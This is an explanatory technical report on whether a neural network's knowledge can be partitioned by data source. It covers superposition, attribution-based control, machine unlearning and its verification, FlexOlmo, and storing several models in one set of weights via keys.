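# Can a neural network's knowledge be split by data source?

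## The question and the background it needs

A neural network trained on data from several sources stores what it learned from all of them in one set of numbers. Researchers in privacy, copyright and AI safety want to know whether they can split that knowledge by source, so that an operator could switch off or remove what the network learned from one source while the rest keeps working.

A company might train a language model, a network that predicts how a text continues, on a hospital's patient records, a newspaper's archive and text from the public web. Each is a *source*, a body of training data with one origin or owner. Some months after the model goes into service, the newspaper might withdraw its permission. The company can delete its copy of the archive in minutes, but it then has to decide what to do about the model.

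If the newspaper withdrew its archive, the model would certainly have to lose the archive passages it can recite word for word and the facts that only this newspaper reported. It is less clear whether it should lose an election result that thousands of web pages also printed. The archive also helped the model learn English grammar, as the other two sources did, and nobody would want the model to lose its grammar because one publisher left. It is also unclear where any of this is stored. The trained model is a file of numbers, billions of them in current systems, and nothing in the file shows how much each source contributed to each number.

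### How a network holds what it learned

The numbers in the file are the network's *parameters*. Most are weights, which multiply the values passing through the network. Training sets the parameters, and they don't change afterwards. When someone enters a text, the network computes other numbers, called *activations*, from the text and the weights. Activations last only as long as the computation. Whatever the newspaper contributed therefore persists in the parameters and affects an answer through the activations.

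Training works by gradient descent. The network receives a batch of text samples and predicts, at each position, what comes next. A formula called the loss scores how wrong the predictions were. For every weight, calculus then gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The training program moves each weight a small distance against the average gradient of the batch:

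new weight = old weight − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here g₁ to gₙ are the gradients from the n samples, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose one weight is 0.500 and a batch holds one sample from each source, with gradients of −0.2 (hospital), +0.5 (newspaper) and −0.6 (web). Their average is −0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.510, and the program keeps the new weight and discards the three gradients. Real training refines this rule and repeats the step many thousands of times.

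Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two components. *Attention* gathers information from the vectors of other tokens, so the vector for "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. The *feedforward block* works on each token separately. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes a simple form of this block, which multiplies the vector x by one matrix of weights, replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies the result by a second matrix: W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x). Each component adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the vector is a running total. The network uses the final total to calculate a score for every possible next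 token.

A layer's vector of activations is its *representation* of the input, and researchers usually describe its contents in terms of *features*, properties of the input that the network encodes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "mentions a dog" as an example. On the standard model each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and the representation is a weighted sum of these directions:

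h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ its strength in the present input. That trained networks encode high-level concepts in this way is a hypothesis, the linear representation hypothesis, and much of the research on the insides of language models assumes it.

The directions need not line up with the individual coordinates of the vector, which researchers call neurons. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features in a space of two neurons. If each feature has a neuron to itself, anyone can read the features off the neurons. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. The first feature at strength 2 produces the activations (1.41, 1.41), so both neurons respond to it, and both respond to the second feature too. No information has gone missing, because projecting the vector onto the first direction still returns 2 and projecting it onto the second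 returns 0. But someone who deleted a neuron in order to delete a feature would damage both. (A layer can also encode more features than it has dimensions, in which case some directions must overlap, an arrangement known as *superposition*.)

In a *distributed representation*, each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps encode many features. The idea is older than language models. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) recalls the "grandmother cell", a joke among neuroscientists about a single brain cell that would respond only to one's grandmother, and the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The same thing happens in artificial networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a neuron that might respond to city names, date formats, programming-language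 tokens and proper names, depending on context. In the company's model, such a neuron could respond to both the newspaper's datelines and the hospital's admission dates.

One widely used design, the *mixture of experts*, does divide a network into blocks. As *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) explains, it replaces the single feedforward block in a layer with several parallel ones, called experts, and a *router* selects a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector by a small learned matrix to get one score per expert. The network runs only the experts with the highest scores, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs, weighted by score. Developers like this design because it lets them build a very large network without having to run all of it for each token. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, has 8 experts per layer and runs 2 for each token, so it uses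 about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters at a time. Later models have many more experts, each smaller. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 and Kimi-K2 has 384, according to *Tying the Loop* (2026).

Ordinary training does not aim to divide experts by data source, although the word "expert" suggests a specialist in medicine or news. The router described in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) receives only the token's vector, with no label for where the text came from, and it selects experts again at every layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in that study, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and runs 8 per layer, so each token passes through 384 of 6,144 experts.

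### Attribution-based control

*AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, a 2025 position paper from OpenMined, makes the fullest case for splitting a neural network's knowledge by data source. OpenMined is a non-profit foundation that builds open-source software for drawing on private data without collecting it in one place. Its executive director, Andrew Trask, and its head of policy, Lacey Strahm, made the same case to American policymakers in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The two texts therefore represent one party's view.

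Both begin by arguing that the shortage of training data is really a shortage of owners willing to share it. The largest training set that Trask and Strahm list is about 180 terabytes, while the world has digitised some 180 zettabytes. That is a billion times as much, a larger gap than their title claims, though raw volume is a poor guide to how much of the data would be useful for training. In their account, hospitals, banks and publishers hold back because of what OpenMined calls use bundling. An owner who hands over a copy of their data supports every prediction the model will ever make, so an owner who objects to some of those predictions can only refuse them all.

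Trask and Strahm propose *attribution-based control* as the remedy, and define it by two criteria that a system must meet, whatever its technology. Data owners must be able to control which predictions their data supports, and users must be able to control which sources contribute to the predictions they receive. The hospital in the example could let its data support answers to its own doctors' questions but not an insurer's, and a reader who distrusts the newspaper could ask for an answer that doesn't use it. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* also describes this control as a matter of degree, since owners decide how much they contribute to each prediction.

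OpenMined's position paper argues from these criteria that a model's knowledge has to be partitioned by source, because otherwise the sources cannot exercise their control independently. If the newspaper's and the hospital's contributions are stored in the same weights, neither can be removed without affecting the other.

According to the paper, the *addition problem* prevents this in present systems. In OpenMined's example, someone who learns that two numbers add up to 7 cannot tell whether they were 1 and 6 or 2 and 5. Concatenating the numbers, which means writing 1 and 6 side by side, keeps both, and a reader can still add them later. But the record gets longer with each number, whereas a sum is always a single number.

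According to the paper, deep learning uses addition when it merges features, pools gradients and updates weights. In the account above, the running vector adds up the layers' outputs, the training step averages the gradients of a batch, and each weight accumulates changes. OpenMined uses *feature mixing* for the way a network blends its inputs as it builds features, and the term also suits any other process that combines contributions from different sources, in activations or in weights. Tracing those contributions backwards by brute force is hopeless, according to the paper, because the number of paths grows exponentially with training, on the order of (w · n)ᵗ for w weights, n examples and t steps. Experiments can test whether addition in a real network hides its terms as thoroughly as the sum of 1 and 6 does.

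OpenMined would keep addition for part of the network. Some patterns, such as grammar, logical operations or the edges of objects in images, appear in a large share of all data, and OpenMined would let the network mix them freely because nobody owns them. It regards other knowledge as sparse and tied to particular sources, such as the capital of France, the rules of chess or a company's proprietary manufacturing process. The proposed network would therefore have a dense section for the common patterns, trained in the usual way, and a sparse section in which concatenation at least partly replaces addition. In this report, the dense section is called the *shared part*, which stays in use whichever sources are switched on, and the sparse section consists of *source parts*, one for each source.

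The plan rests on three hypotheses, which the paper sets out by name:

1. **General separability.** Neural networks can separate common from source-specific information by means of privacy filters. The filters in question come from *differential privacy*, a body of techniques that bounds how much any one record or source can change the outcome of training. What many sources have in common gets past such a bound and what only one of them contains largely does not, so OpenMined hopes to use it as a sieve.
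2. **Source-specific separability.** The sparse section can be partitioned further, by source, so that each data provider has a part to control. In the example, the newspaper's reporting and the hospital's case histories would end up in different places.
3. **Source-specific synthesizability.** The parts from different sources can be combined efficiently. A doctor who asks whether the hospital's patients suffered from a fault that only the newspaper reported needs an answer that draws on both. (The paper's own sentence speaks of combining "dense sections", although the name it gives the hypothesis points to the source-specific ones.)

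OpenMined gives two different impressions of how far all this has been shown. Its paper's title says the data problem can be solved "through existing techniques". The body says the three hypotheses are assumptions that "will require empirical validation", and counts them as requirements for enforcing attribution and control by technical means. Two pages later, OpenMined says it has already shown that such architectures are possible. Trask and Strahm go further and call attribution-based control "an achievable present reality". They cite existing methods, including mixtures of experts, retrieval (in which a model looks up records in an outside store when a question arrives), the merging of separately trained models, and FlexOlmo, a mixture of experts in which different data owners can train experts on their own. The claim that existing techniques are enough is compatible with the need for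 validation if "existing" refers to the components. Trask and Strahm concede that these were developed independently and that somebody still has to assemble them.

OpenMined's more recent writing leans towards keeping source knowledge out of the weights. Its article for publishers, *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient* (2026), describes attribution-based control as an arrangement in which a publisher's text stays on the publisher's own servers and AI systems query it there, on terms the publisher sets and can revoke. *Federating AI with Attribution-Based Control*, which introduces OpenMined's software, still lists mixtures of experts and hybrid designs alongside retrieval. Another OpenMined post, *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* (2026), says that the framework does not prescribe how to combine models, but that attribution by source becomes substantially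 harder to recover once their weights have been merged.

Some reasons for wanting a split have nothing to do with a market for data. A person or publisher may withdraw consent, as the newspaper did. Licences also expire, and News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI raises the question of what a model should still contain after the term ends. Access limits require something more flexible than removal. A hospital that lets only its own staff draw on patient records needs a model that can switch between running with those records and without them. Developers may also want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as biological data that could help someone make a weapon. This requires a split by topic instead of by source, because the same dangerous procedure may appear in a journal, a textbook and a web forum, and removing one source's contribution would leave the procedure in the model.

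## What would count as a split by source

OpenMined's three hypotheses are about what neural networks can do in general. To judge whether a particular network is split by source, an engineer needs a definition with conditions to check.

Let D₁ to Dₙ be closed sources, each available only to its owner, and let D₀ be public data that anyone may use. A split by source consists of a shared part S, a source part Pᵢ for each closed source Dᵢ, and a rule that combines S with any selection of source parts into a working model. In the company's case the hospital and the newspaper are closed sources and the web text is public. The company could then run the shared part alone, with either source part, or with both. Such a system counts as split by source if it meets four conditions:

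1. **Removal.** Without Pᵢ, the system matches the *reference model*, which is a model trained from the start without Dᵢ.
2. **Independent training.** The owner of Dᵢ can compute Pᵢ without access to any other closed source.
3. **Selective use.** Every selection of source parts runs without retraining.
4. **Joint value.** The combination does better than its best single part.

Selective use covers access limits such as the hospital's. Twenty sources give 2²⁰ possible selections of sources, a little over a million, which is too many to train a separate model for each.

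The definition needs all four conditions, because two familiar designs each meet some of them without being a useful split. If the company trains a separate model for each source, it can delete any model, train each without the others and run whichever it likes. But no model is trained on both the patient records and the newspaper's archive, so none can answer a question that depends on both. A single model trained on the pooled data can draw on every source at once, but the company must gather all the data in one place to train it, and must retrain it whenever someone wants a source left out.

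A set of parts can score higher than any one of them without the parts working together. On a test that mixes medical questions with questions about the news, for example, a rule that only sends each question to the right specialist will beat either specialist alone. A question that no single part can answer is therefore a better test of joint value.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, set two formal requirements for their mixture of experts, which correspond to independent training and removal. Training must not require anyone to have joint access to all the datasets, since each owner trains a module alone, and removing a module must guarantee the complete removal of its data. The design also allows selective use, since an operator can drop an expert when the model runs. They leave joint value to experiments, in which their eight-part model averaged 52.4 on their benchmarks,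 against 42.4 for the best single model. "Complete removal" of a dataset does not specify what the model should still know afterwards, so the definition needs a reference model.

### The reference model

Two training runs on the same data produce different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the batches are random. It would therefore make no sense to demand that a model after removal equal one particular retrained model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, compare distributions instead. In the notation of *Learning to Unlearn* (2026), which uses the same standard, removal is exact when

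distribution of U(D, Dᵢ, A(D)) = distribution of A(D without Dᵢ)

Here A is the training procedure, A(D) is the model it produced from all the data, and U is the removal procedure. Training on all the data and then removing the source must produce each possible model with exactly the same probability as training without the source.

Researchers often accept approximate removal. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a public competition, uses a definition with two tolerances, ε and δ. For any set of possible models, the probability of landing in that set after removal may be at most e^ε times the probability after retraining, plus δ, and the same bound must hold with the two probabilities swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no probability differs by more than a factor of about 1.105. When both are zero, removal is exact. *Machine Unlearning* (2023), a survey, also separates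 a strong form of the approximate test, which compares the models' parameters, from a weak form, which compares only their outputs. The weak form might be enough for a company that answers questions through a website, but if the company publishes the parameters, anyone can look for traces that the outputs don't show.

The reference model must come from the same training procedure as the model under test. For a network built from parts, the reference is the same network of parts, built without Dᵢ. If engineers used an ordinary pooled model as the reference instead, any accuracy lost by training in parts would look like a failure of removal. They can measure that loss separately by comparing the full combination with a pooled model trained on the same data.

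For a large model, the retrained reference model usually doesn't exist, because the purpose of a split is to avoid retraining. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) objects that the retrained model is often unknown or impossible to audit. It instead requires that the model's outputs not vary with whether the examples came only from the retained data or from a mixture that includes the withdrawn source. An auditor could check this without training a second model, but the condition applies only to the model's outputs, not to what its weights contain.

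Testing for removal without a reference model can mislead. In the most obvious test, an auditor gives the model the opening of a withdrawn article and checks whether it completes the text word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, applied this test to models that had never seen the withdrawn text. They trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could recite when given the first. The model with 1.6 billion parameters could complete 151,598 such passages. They then deleted these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages, and for every such passage that the researchers looked up, near-copies remained in the data. An auditor who expected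 no completions would have concluded that removal had failed, although these were reference models and removal was perfect. Comparing a model with its reference avoids this error by measuring how much more the model recites than the reference does.

### Removal by construction and removal by test

An operator can justify saying that a source is gone in two ways. Removal is *by construction* if Pᵢ depends only on Dᵢ and public data, and nothing that stays behind depends on Dᵢ. Deleting Pᵢ then leaves exactly what the company would have had without the source, so no test is needed. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses the term structural removal for methods that guarantee exclusion through the way training is organised. In all other cases, removal is *by test*, meaning that someone alters a finished model or switches part of it off, then measures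 whether it behaves like the reference.

For removal by construction, the source parts must be trained independently, and neither the shared part nor the combining rule can depend on data that might be removed. Bourtoule and colleagues, who train separate models on separate portions of the data and let them vote, warn that the voting rule should not involve the training data, because it might then need unlearning too. They tried a learned controller that weighted the models' votes, but found the gain in accuracy too modest to justify retraining it after withdrawals.

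FlexOlmo has an optional step that raises this problem. After combining the experts, its developers can tune the router on public documents that resemble each closed source, which they choose with a classifier trained to distinguish that source from public text. If the newspaper then leaves, the other experts' routing weights still reflect documents chosen using its archive. The effect is probably small, and the company could remove it by repeating the tuning without those documents. Complete removal is strictly guaranteed only if the company skips this step or repeats it in this way.

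Tests have a more basic limit because different datasets can lead to the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed this. In the earlier example of a training step, the newspaper's sample had a gradient of +0.5, and the average over the batch moved the weight from 0.500 to 0.510. If a web page with the same gradient replaces the newspaper's sample, the weight still moves to 0.510. A real replacement has to match on every weight at once. Thudi and colleagues did this for standard models and datasets to within a small numerical error, and called it *forging*. A company could use forging to produce a training log in which the newspaper's articles never appear, while keeping its model unchanged.

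The finished weights therefore can't prove that the archive played no part in making them. They can still provide evidence that it did, and so that a removal failed, for instance if the model recites exclusive reports far more often than a reference model would. Thudi and colleagues conclude that removal is a property of the procedure, and that the only claim a company can have audited is that it ran a suitable one. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) proposes that the company support this claim by publishing cryptographic proofs that it trained on a stated dataset, that it ran the removal procedure correctly, and that the new dataset lacks the withdrawn record. Removal by construction needs such evidence as much as any other method does, because its guarantee depends on a true account of which data went where.

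Neither kind of removal keeps a source's data confidential while the part of the model trained on it is in use. In the FlexOlmo paper, Shi and colleagues sampled 10,000 documents from the data behind their mathematics expert and gave models the first 32 tokens of each. They counted a document as extracted if any of ten attempts at continuing it was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 0.1% of the documents from a public model that had not been trained on the data, 1.6% from the mathematics expert alone, and 0.7% from the combined model, so training the expert in isolation did not stop some of its data from leaking. They recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy.

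Differential privacy does not amount to removal either. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that it limits a record's influence to a bound above zero, whereas a person who withdraws a record is entitled to have its influence removed entirely. A model trained with a bound of zero could not learn anything.

### Hard cases

Suppose the newspaper and one web page both report a local election result, and the newspaper withdraws. Thudi and colleagues compare this to a Lego castle built with blocks borrowed from friends. Two friends lent identical blocks, only one of which is in the castle, and its owner asks for it back. The question is whether the builder may return the unused block instead. By the reference-model test, the company's model may keep the election result, because a model trained without the newspaper would still have learned it from the web page. But that model would have been trained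 on the result once instead of twice, so it might reproduce it less reliably, in which case the company's model should too.

Deleting the newspaper's part can also erase too much. Developers often remove duplicate passages before training. If the company kept only the newspaper's copy of a report that was also on the web, deleting the newspaper's part would erase a fact that the reference model knows.

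A conclusion may need one premise from each of two sources. Say the hospital's records show which patients have a certain pacemaker, and only the newspaper reported that this pacemaker has a fault. If a doctor asks which patients are at risk, the model should be able to answer only when both parts are on. The conclusion is in neither source part and arises only when the rule combines them, so a question like this can establish joint value. Such conclusions can also undermine removal. If the company saves the model's answers and later trains the shared part on them, the model will still have the list of at-risk patients after the newspaper's part is removed, although the reference model could never have produced it.

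English grammar seems simpler. It can be learned from any of the sources, so the reference model has it whichever one is removed. OpenMined assigns grammar to the shared part because nobody owns it, and the reference-model test gives the same result without considering ownership. The test gives a different result if the newspaper is the only source in Welsh. Removing the newspaper should then remove Welsh grammar too, even though nobody owns Welsh. Whether knowledge is common therefore depends on what else is in the collection. In practice, if the public data are enough to learn grammar well, the shared part can be trained on them alone and doesn't depend on any closed source. If they aren't, the developer has to train the shared part partly on closed sources, and removing one of those from it can no longer be exact by construction.

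Quoted text counts as part of the source it appears in, even when it was first published in another. If a blog quotes three paragraphs of a newspaper article, those paragraphs are part of the web data, and a reference model trained without the newspaper's archive will still be trained on them. Under the definition, the model may keep them. A publisher who wants its words removed wherever they appear is asking to remove a larger source, made up of the archive and every copy of its text. Someone would then have to search the other sources for copies, and if those sources are closed, the search would break the rule that each owner works without access to the rest.

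Such a search also discards a lot of text and can still miss some of what it should find. When Liu and colleagues deleted every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed passage, the retrained model completed only about 1% of the passages, but the filter had discarded about 31% of the training tokens. Most of the passages the model still completed were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. They also showed that a model can learn a text without training on any long match to it. They took a recent text of about 250 tokens, made up to 2,000 copies with some tokens replaced at random, and trained existing models on those copies. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to recite the original when every token had a 50% chance of being replaced.

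A split by source is the wrong way to remove a topic that appears in many sources, such as the hazardous knowledge mentioned earlier. Bogen and colleagues explain that an engineer can leave a file out of the training set, but "Spiderman" is a pattern that a model assembles from many files. A model trained without any copyrighted pictures of him might still draw something that resembles him. They use the term "output suppression" for stopping a model from producing such material, which is a different goal from removal and needs different methods. Dividing the network more finely doesn't help much either. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* notes that if the data to be forgotten are spread over all the separately trained components, retraining those components takes as much computation as retraining everything.

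Experiments on splitting often blur the distinction between topic and owner, because data sorted by topic is easier to obtain. In FlexOlmo, for example, a classifier picked the news and creative-writing sets out of a public web crawl. Experiments with such sets can show that a part trained on news is useful and easy to detach. They are less informative about separating two rival newspapers that reported the same events, because the parts trained on them would overlap far more.

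### Several models in the same weights

In FlexOlmo each source part has its own parameters, but the definition does not require this. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored dozens of models in a single set of weights and retrieved each one with a key.

Let W₁ to W_K be the weight matrices that K models would use in a given layer. Each model k has a key Cₖ, which is an invertible matrix. The method transforms each model's weights with the inverse of its key and adds up the results:

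W = W₁C₁⁻¹ + W₂C₂⁻¹ + … + W_K C_K⁻¹

To retrieve model k, the network multiplies the sum by Cₖ. The key cancels its inverse, leaving Wₖ plus the other models' weights, each scrambled by a mismatched pair of keys. In the version that needs the fewest resources, a key is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each input to the layer. Applying the key flips the signs of some inputs, and applying it again restores them, so each key is its own inverse.

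A small example has two models with four weights each:

| | Weights | Key | Weights × key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3, 1, 2, 2 | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 3, −1, 2, −2 |
| Model 2 | 2, 1, 3, 3 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 2, 1, −3, −3 |
| Stored sum | | | 5, 0, −1, −5 |

For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), model 1 alone would output 8 and model 2 alone would output 9. Applying the first key to the stored sum gives 5, 0, −1, 5, which add up to 9, so the answer is off by 1 from model 1's output. Applying the second key gives 5, 0, 1, 5, which add up to 11, so the answer is off by 2 from model 2's output. Without a key, the stored sum gives −1, which matches neither model's output.

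The errors are this large because the layer has only four inputs. With random keys the remainder averages zero, and Cheung and colleagues show that its variance is proportional to (K − 1)/M, where M is the number of inputs. For 50 models this ratio is 0.38 in a layer with 128 inputs and 0.024 in a layer with 2,048. Their experimental results are consistent with this. They trained networks on 50 tasks in sequence. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled in a new order. An ordinary network averaged 61.8% accuracy on the last ten tasks because it kept overwriting what it had learned, whereas a network with sign keys averaged 97.6%. With 2,048 units per layer, the accuracy of the network with sign keys on the first task barely changed while it learned the other 49.

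Measured against the four conditions, the method does about as well as a set of separate models, with some complications:

- **Removal** depends on what the operator does. Throwing away a key isn't enough, because the model's weights remain in the sum, where they disturb every other model and where anyone with a copy of the key can still read them. An operator who has kept Wᵢ can subtract WᵢCᵢ⁻¹, and if the models were trained separately this restores exactly the sum that would have existed without model i. But keeping a copy of every model gives up the saving in storage that motivated the method.
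- **Independent training** holds if each owner trains alone and the operator adds up the results. In the digit experiments, the models instead trained inside the sum, one after another. Cheung and colleagues prove that each update is then only approximately what it would have been in isolation, so a later model carries slight traces of the earlier ones.
- **Selective use** works for one model at a time. The researchers did blend the keys of neighbouring moments in a task with slowly rotating images, and this improved accuracy, but they didn't test whether two keys could combine two unrelated bodies of knowledge.
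- **Joint value** is missing. Each key retrieves one model, slightly noisier than it would have been alone, and nothing lets that model use what the others know.

The method is also a partial exception to the addition problem. Nobody can recover 1 and 6 from their sum alone, but here 50 models remain usable after their weights are added together, because the layer has many more dimensions than any one model needs and the keys were assigned before the addition. In ordinary training, nobody assigns keys. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) examined networks trained on several arithmetic tasks at once and found that the solutions overlapped in the same weight matrices. Removing one solution would first require working out what distinguishes it from the others.

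## How features from different sources come to share dimensions

Ordinary training on pooled data sets the directions of all features together, without recording which source each feature came from. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the newspaper's features may overlap with the hospital's. Deleting the newspaper's features may then damage the hospital's.

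### Overlap and interference

In the model of a layer given earlier, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d, a layer with m dimensions represents d features, each with a direction wᵢ and a strength fᵢ. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h with wᵢ, which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. If every direction has length 1, this gives

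wᵢ · h = fᵢ + the sum of fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) over all other features j

The first term is the value the engineer wants. The rest is *interference*, the error that other active features add. For directions of length 1, the inner product wᵢ · wⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose the hospital's feature "mentions a pacemaker" and the newspaper's feature "reports a product recall" have an inner product of 0.1. A news story that activates the recall feature at strength 2 then adds 0.2 to the pacemaker readout, even if the story doesn't mention pacemakers.

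A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. Shi and colleagues, in the survey of superposition cited earlier, give the least overlap that any arrangement of d > m directions of length 1 can have:

sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all pairs i ≠ j ≥ d(d − m)/m

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. The inner products form a d × d table with ones on the diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, at m × (d/m)² = d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves a minimum of d(d − m)/m for the sum over pairs.

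Under a related bound, the worst pair of features must overlap by at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). For d = 40,000 features in m = 4,000 dimensions, this is only 0.015. Such small overlaps matter when many features are active at once. If 50 other features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps of 0.015 vary in sign, the errors typically add up to about √50 × 0.015, or 0.11. If all 40,000 were active, the typical error would be 3, three times the signal. Packing many features into a layer therefore works only if few of them are active on any one input, a property researchers call *sparsity*.

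### When training makes features share dimensions

The bound describes what happens if a network represents more features than it has dimensions, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such a network instead of one that represents the m most useful features and drops the others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this question in networks small enough to inspect completely.

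Their artificial inputs are lists of feature values. Each value is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and is trained to reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a list of learned constants (biases). The loss multiplies each feature's squared error by its *importance*, a number the researchers set to stand for how much representing that feature would help a real network.

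With 20 features, 5 dimensions and no sparsity, the trained network represented only the five most important features, each in its own dimension. As the features became sparser, the network represented more than five. The less important features began to share dimensions first, in pairs with opposite directions, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions longest. At high sparsity, all features shared dimensions. A version without the ReLU never represented more than five features, however sparse the inputs were.

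Sharing a dimension can reduce error because the ReLU removes some of the interference. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension with h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is on, at strength 1, with probability p. The network reads feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h). If only feature 1 is on, h is 1, so feature 1 is read correctly as 1 and the ReLU turns the unwanted −1 for feature 2 into 0. The network makes a mistake only when both features are on, because then h is 0 and both are read as off. Its expected squared error is 2p², whereas a network that stores feature 1 perfectly and ignores feature 2 has an error of p. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.10 without it.

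Elhage and colleagues also found that the arrangement changes abruptly. In their experiments with two features and one dimension, a small change in sparsity or importance could switch the second feature from not being represented to sharing the dimension, or from sharing it to occupying it alone.

Which features share a dimension depends on how often they occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions and two pairs of features. When the features in a pair were always on or off together, training placed them at right angles, where they could not interfere. It placed features that were never on together in opposite directions, where their interference did no harm. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, there was no room for right angles, and the features in each pair ended up side by side. If there is room for only one of two correlated features, the network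 merges them and represents their sum.

The experiment most similar to the two-source problem used two sets of ten correlated features and a layer of ten dimensions. Training made the ten directions within each set nearly orthogonal, so each set used all ten dimensions and nearly all the overlap was between the sets. A hospital's records and a newspaper's archive resemble two such sets, because drug doses often appear in the same text as ward names but rarely in the same text as a minister's speech. If large networks behave like small ones, ordinary training will tend to keep features from the same source apart and make features from different sources overlap.

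*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) complicates this prediction. It reports that correlated features can also overlap in a way that helps. If two features usually occur together and their directions have a positive inner product, interference from each raises the other's readout on texts where it should be high. This happened with both synthetic data and internet text, especially when the layer was narrow and training penalised large weights. In such a network, features of the same source would also overlap with each other, so deleting one would weaken the others it overlaps with.

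### What a decoder can read back

Overlap by itself doesn't destroy information. Whether someone can recover the feature values depends on the *decoder*, the procedure that computes them from h. Shi and colleagues compare three kinds of decoder in their survey.

A linear decoder only takes weighted sums of the coordinates of h. In the example of two features in one dimension, the best linear decoder explains only half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A decoder that applies a ReLU to its sums explains a share of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 95% when p is 0.05. A sparse decoder searches for the smallest set of active features that would produce h. It can recover values that the other two miss, but it has to run an optimisation for every input instead of one fixed calculation.

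A linear decoder needs a wider layer than a sparse decoder does, and the difference grows with the number of active features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first is that a layer's activations are a weighted sum of feature directions, and the second, *linear accessibility*, is that a linear decoder can recover the features from those activations. If at most k of the d features are active, one linear decoder can read every feature within a fixed error from a layer whose width is on the order of k² log d, and they prove that no arrangement of the features lets a linear decoder work with a much smaller width. A sparse decoder needs a width on the order of only k log(d/k). With a million features and 50 active at a time, these formulas give about 35,000 and 500 dimensions, ignoring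 constant factors.

The required width is large when the decoder must work for every possible combination of k features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, requires only that the decoder succeed with high probability for a given set of active features. A width on the order of k log d is then enough, even for a linear decoder. Such a decoder can be accurate on nearly all texts but wrong on a few combinations of features. Shi and colleagues report that the necessary width is not yet known for decoders that add a ReLU, which are closest to what one layer of a real network can do.

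No decoder can separate two inputs that produce the same h. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane add up to zero, so if all three features are active at equal strength, h is the same as when none is active. These results also assume that the decoder's designer knows the feature directions, which researchers have to estimate in a trained network.

### Storing features and computing with them

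A network both stores features and computes new ones. In the pacemaker example, "this patient is at risk" is the logical AND of a hospital feature and a newspaper feature, so it is active only when both are.

Computing with features takes far more dimensions than storing them. If only a few on/off features are active at a time, a layer can store d of them in on the order of log d dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit that a network needs on the order of d log d bits of parameters if it can be configured to compute any ordered list of d ANDs of these features. If the number of layers and the precision of each parameter are fixed, the network's width must be at least on the order of √(d log d). For a million features, ignoring constant factors, this means about 20 dimensions for storing and 4,500 for computing. The limit applies to a network that must be able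 to compute every such list, and a network built for one particular list may need less.

Known constructions that come near this limit use each neuron for many computations. In one by Hänni and colleagues, which the survey also describes, each neuron receives a random selection of the input features and becomes active when at least two of them are on. A later layer computes the AND of two features (whether both are on) by averaging all the neurons that receive both. Each AND is therefore spread over many neurons, which also contribute to many other ANDs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) explains how the same researchers alternate such layers with error-correcting layers, so that a network of width m can imitate a logical circuit of width about m^1.5. Deleting the neurons behind every AND that involves a newspaper feature would also remove neurons from many ANDs between two hospital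 features.

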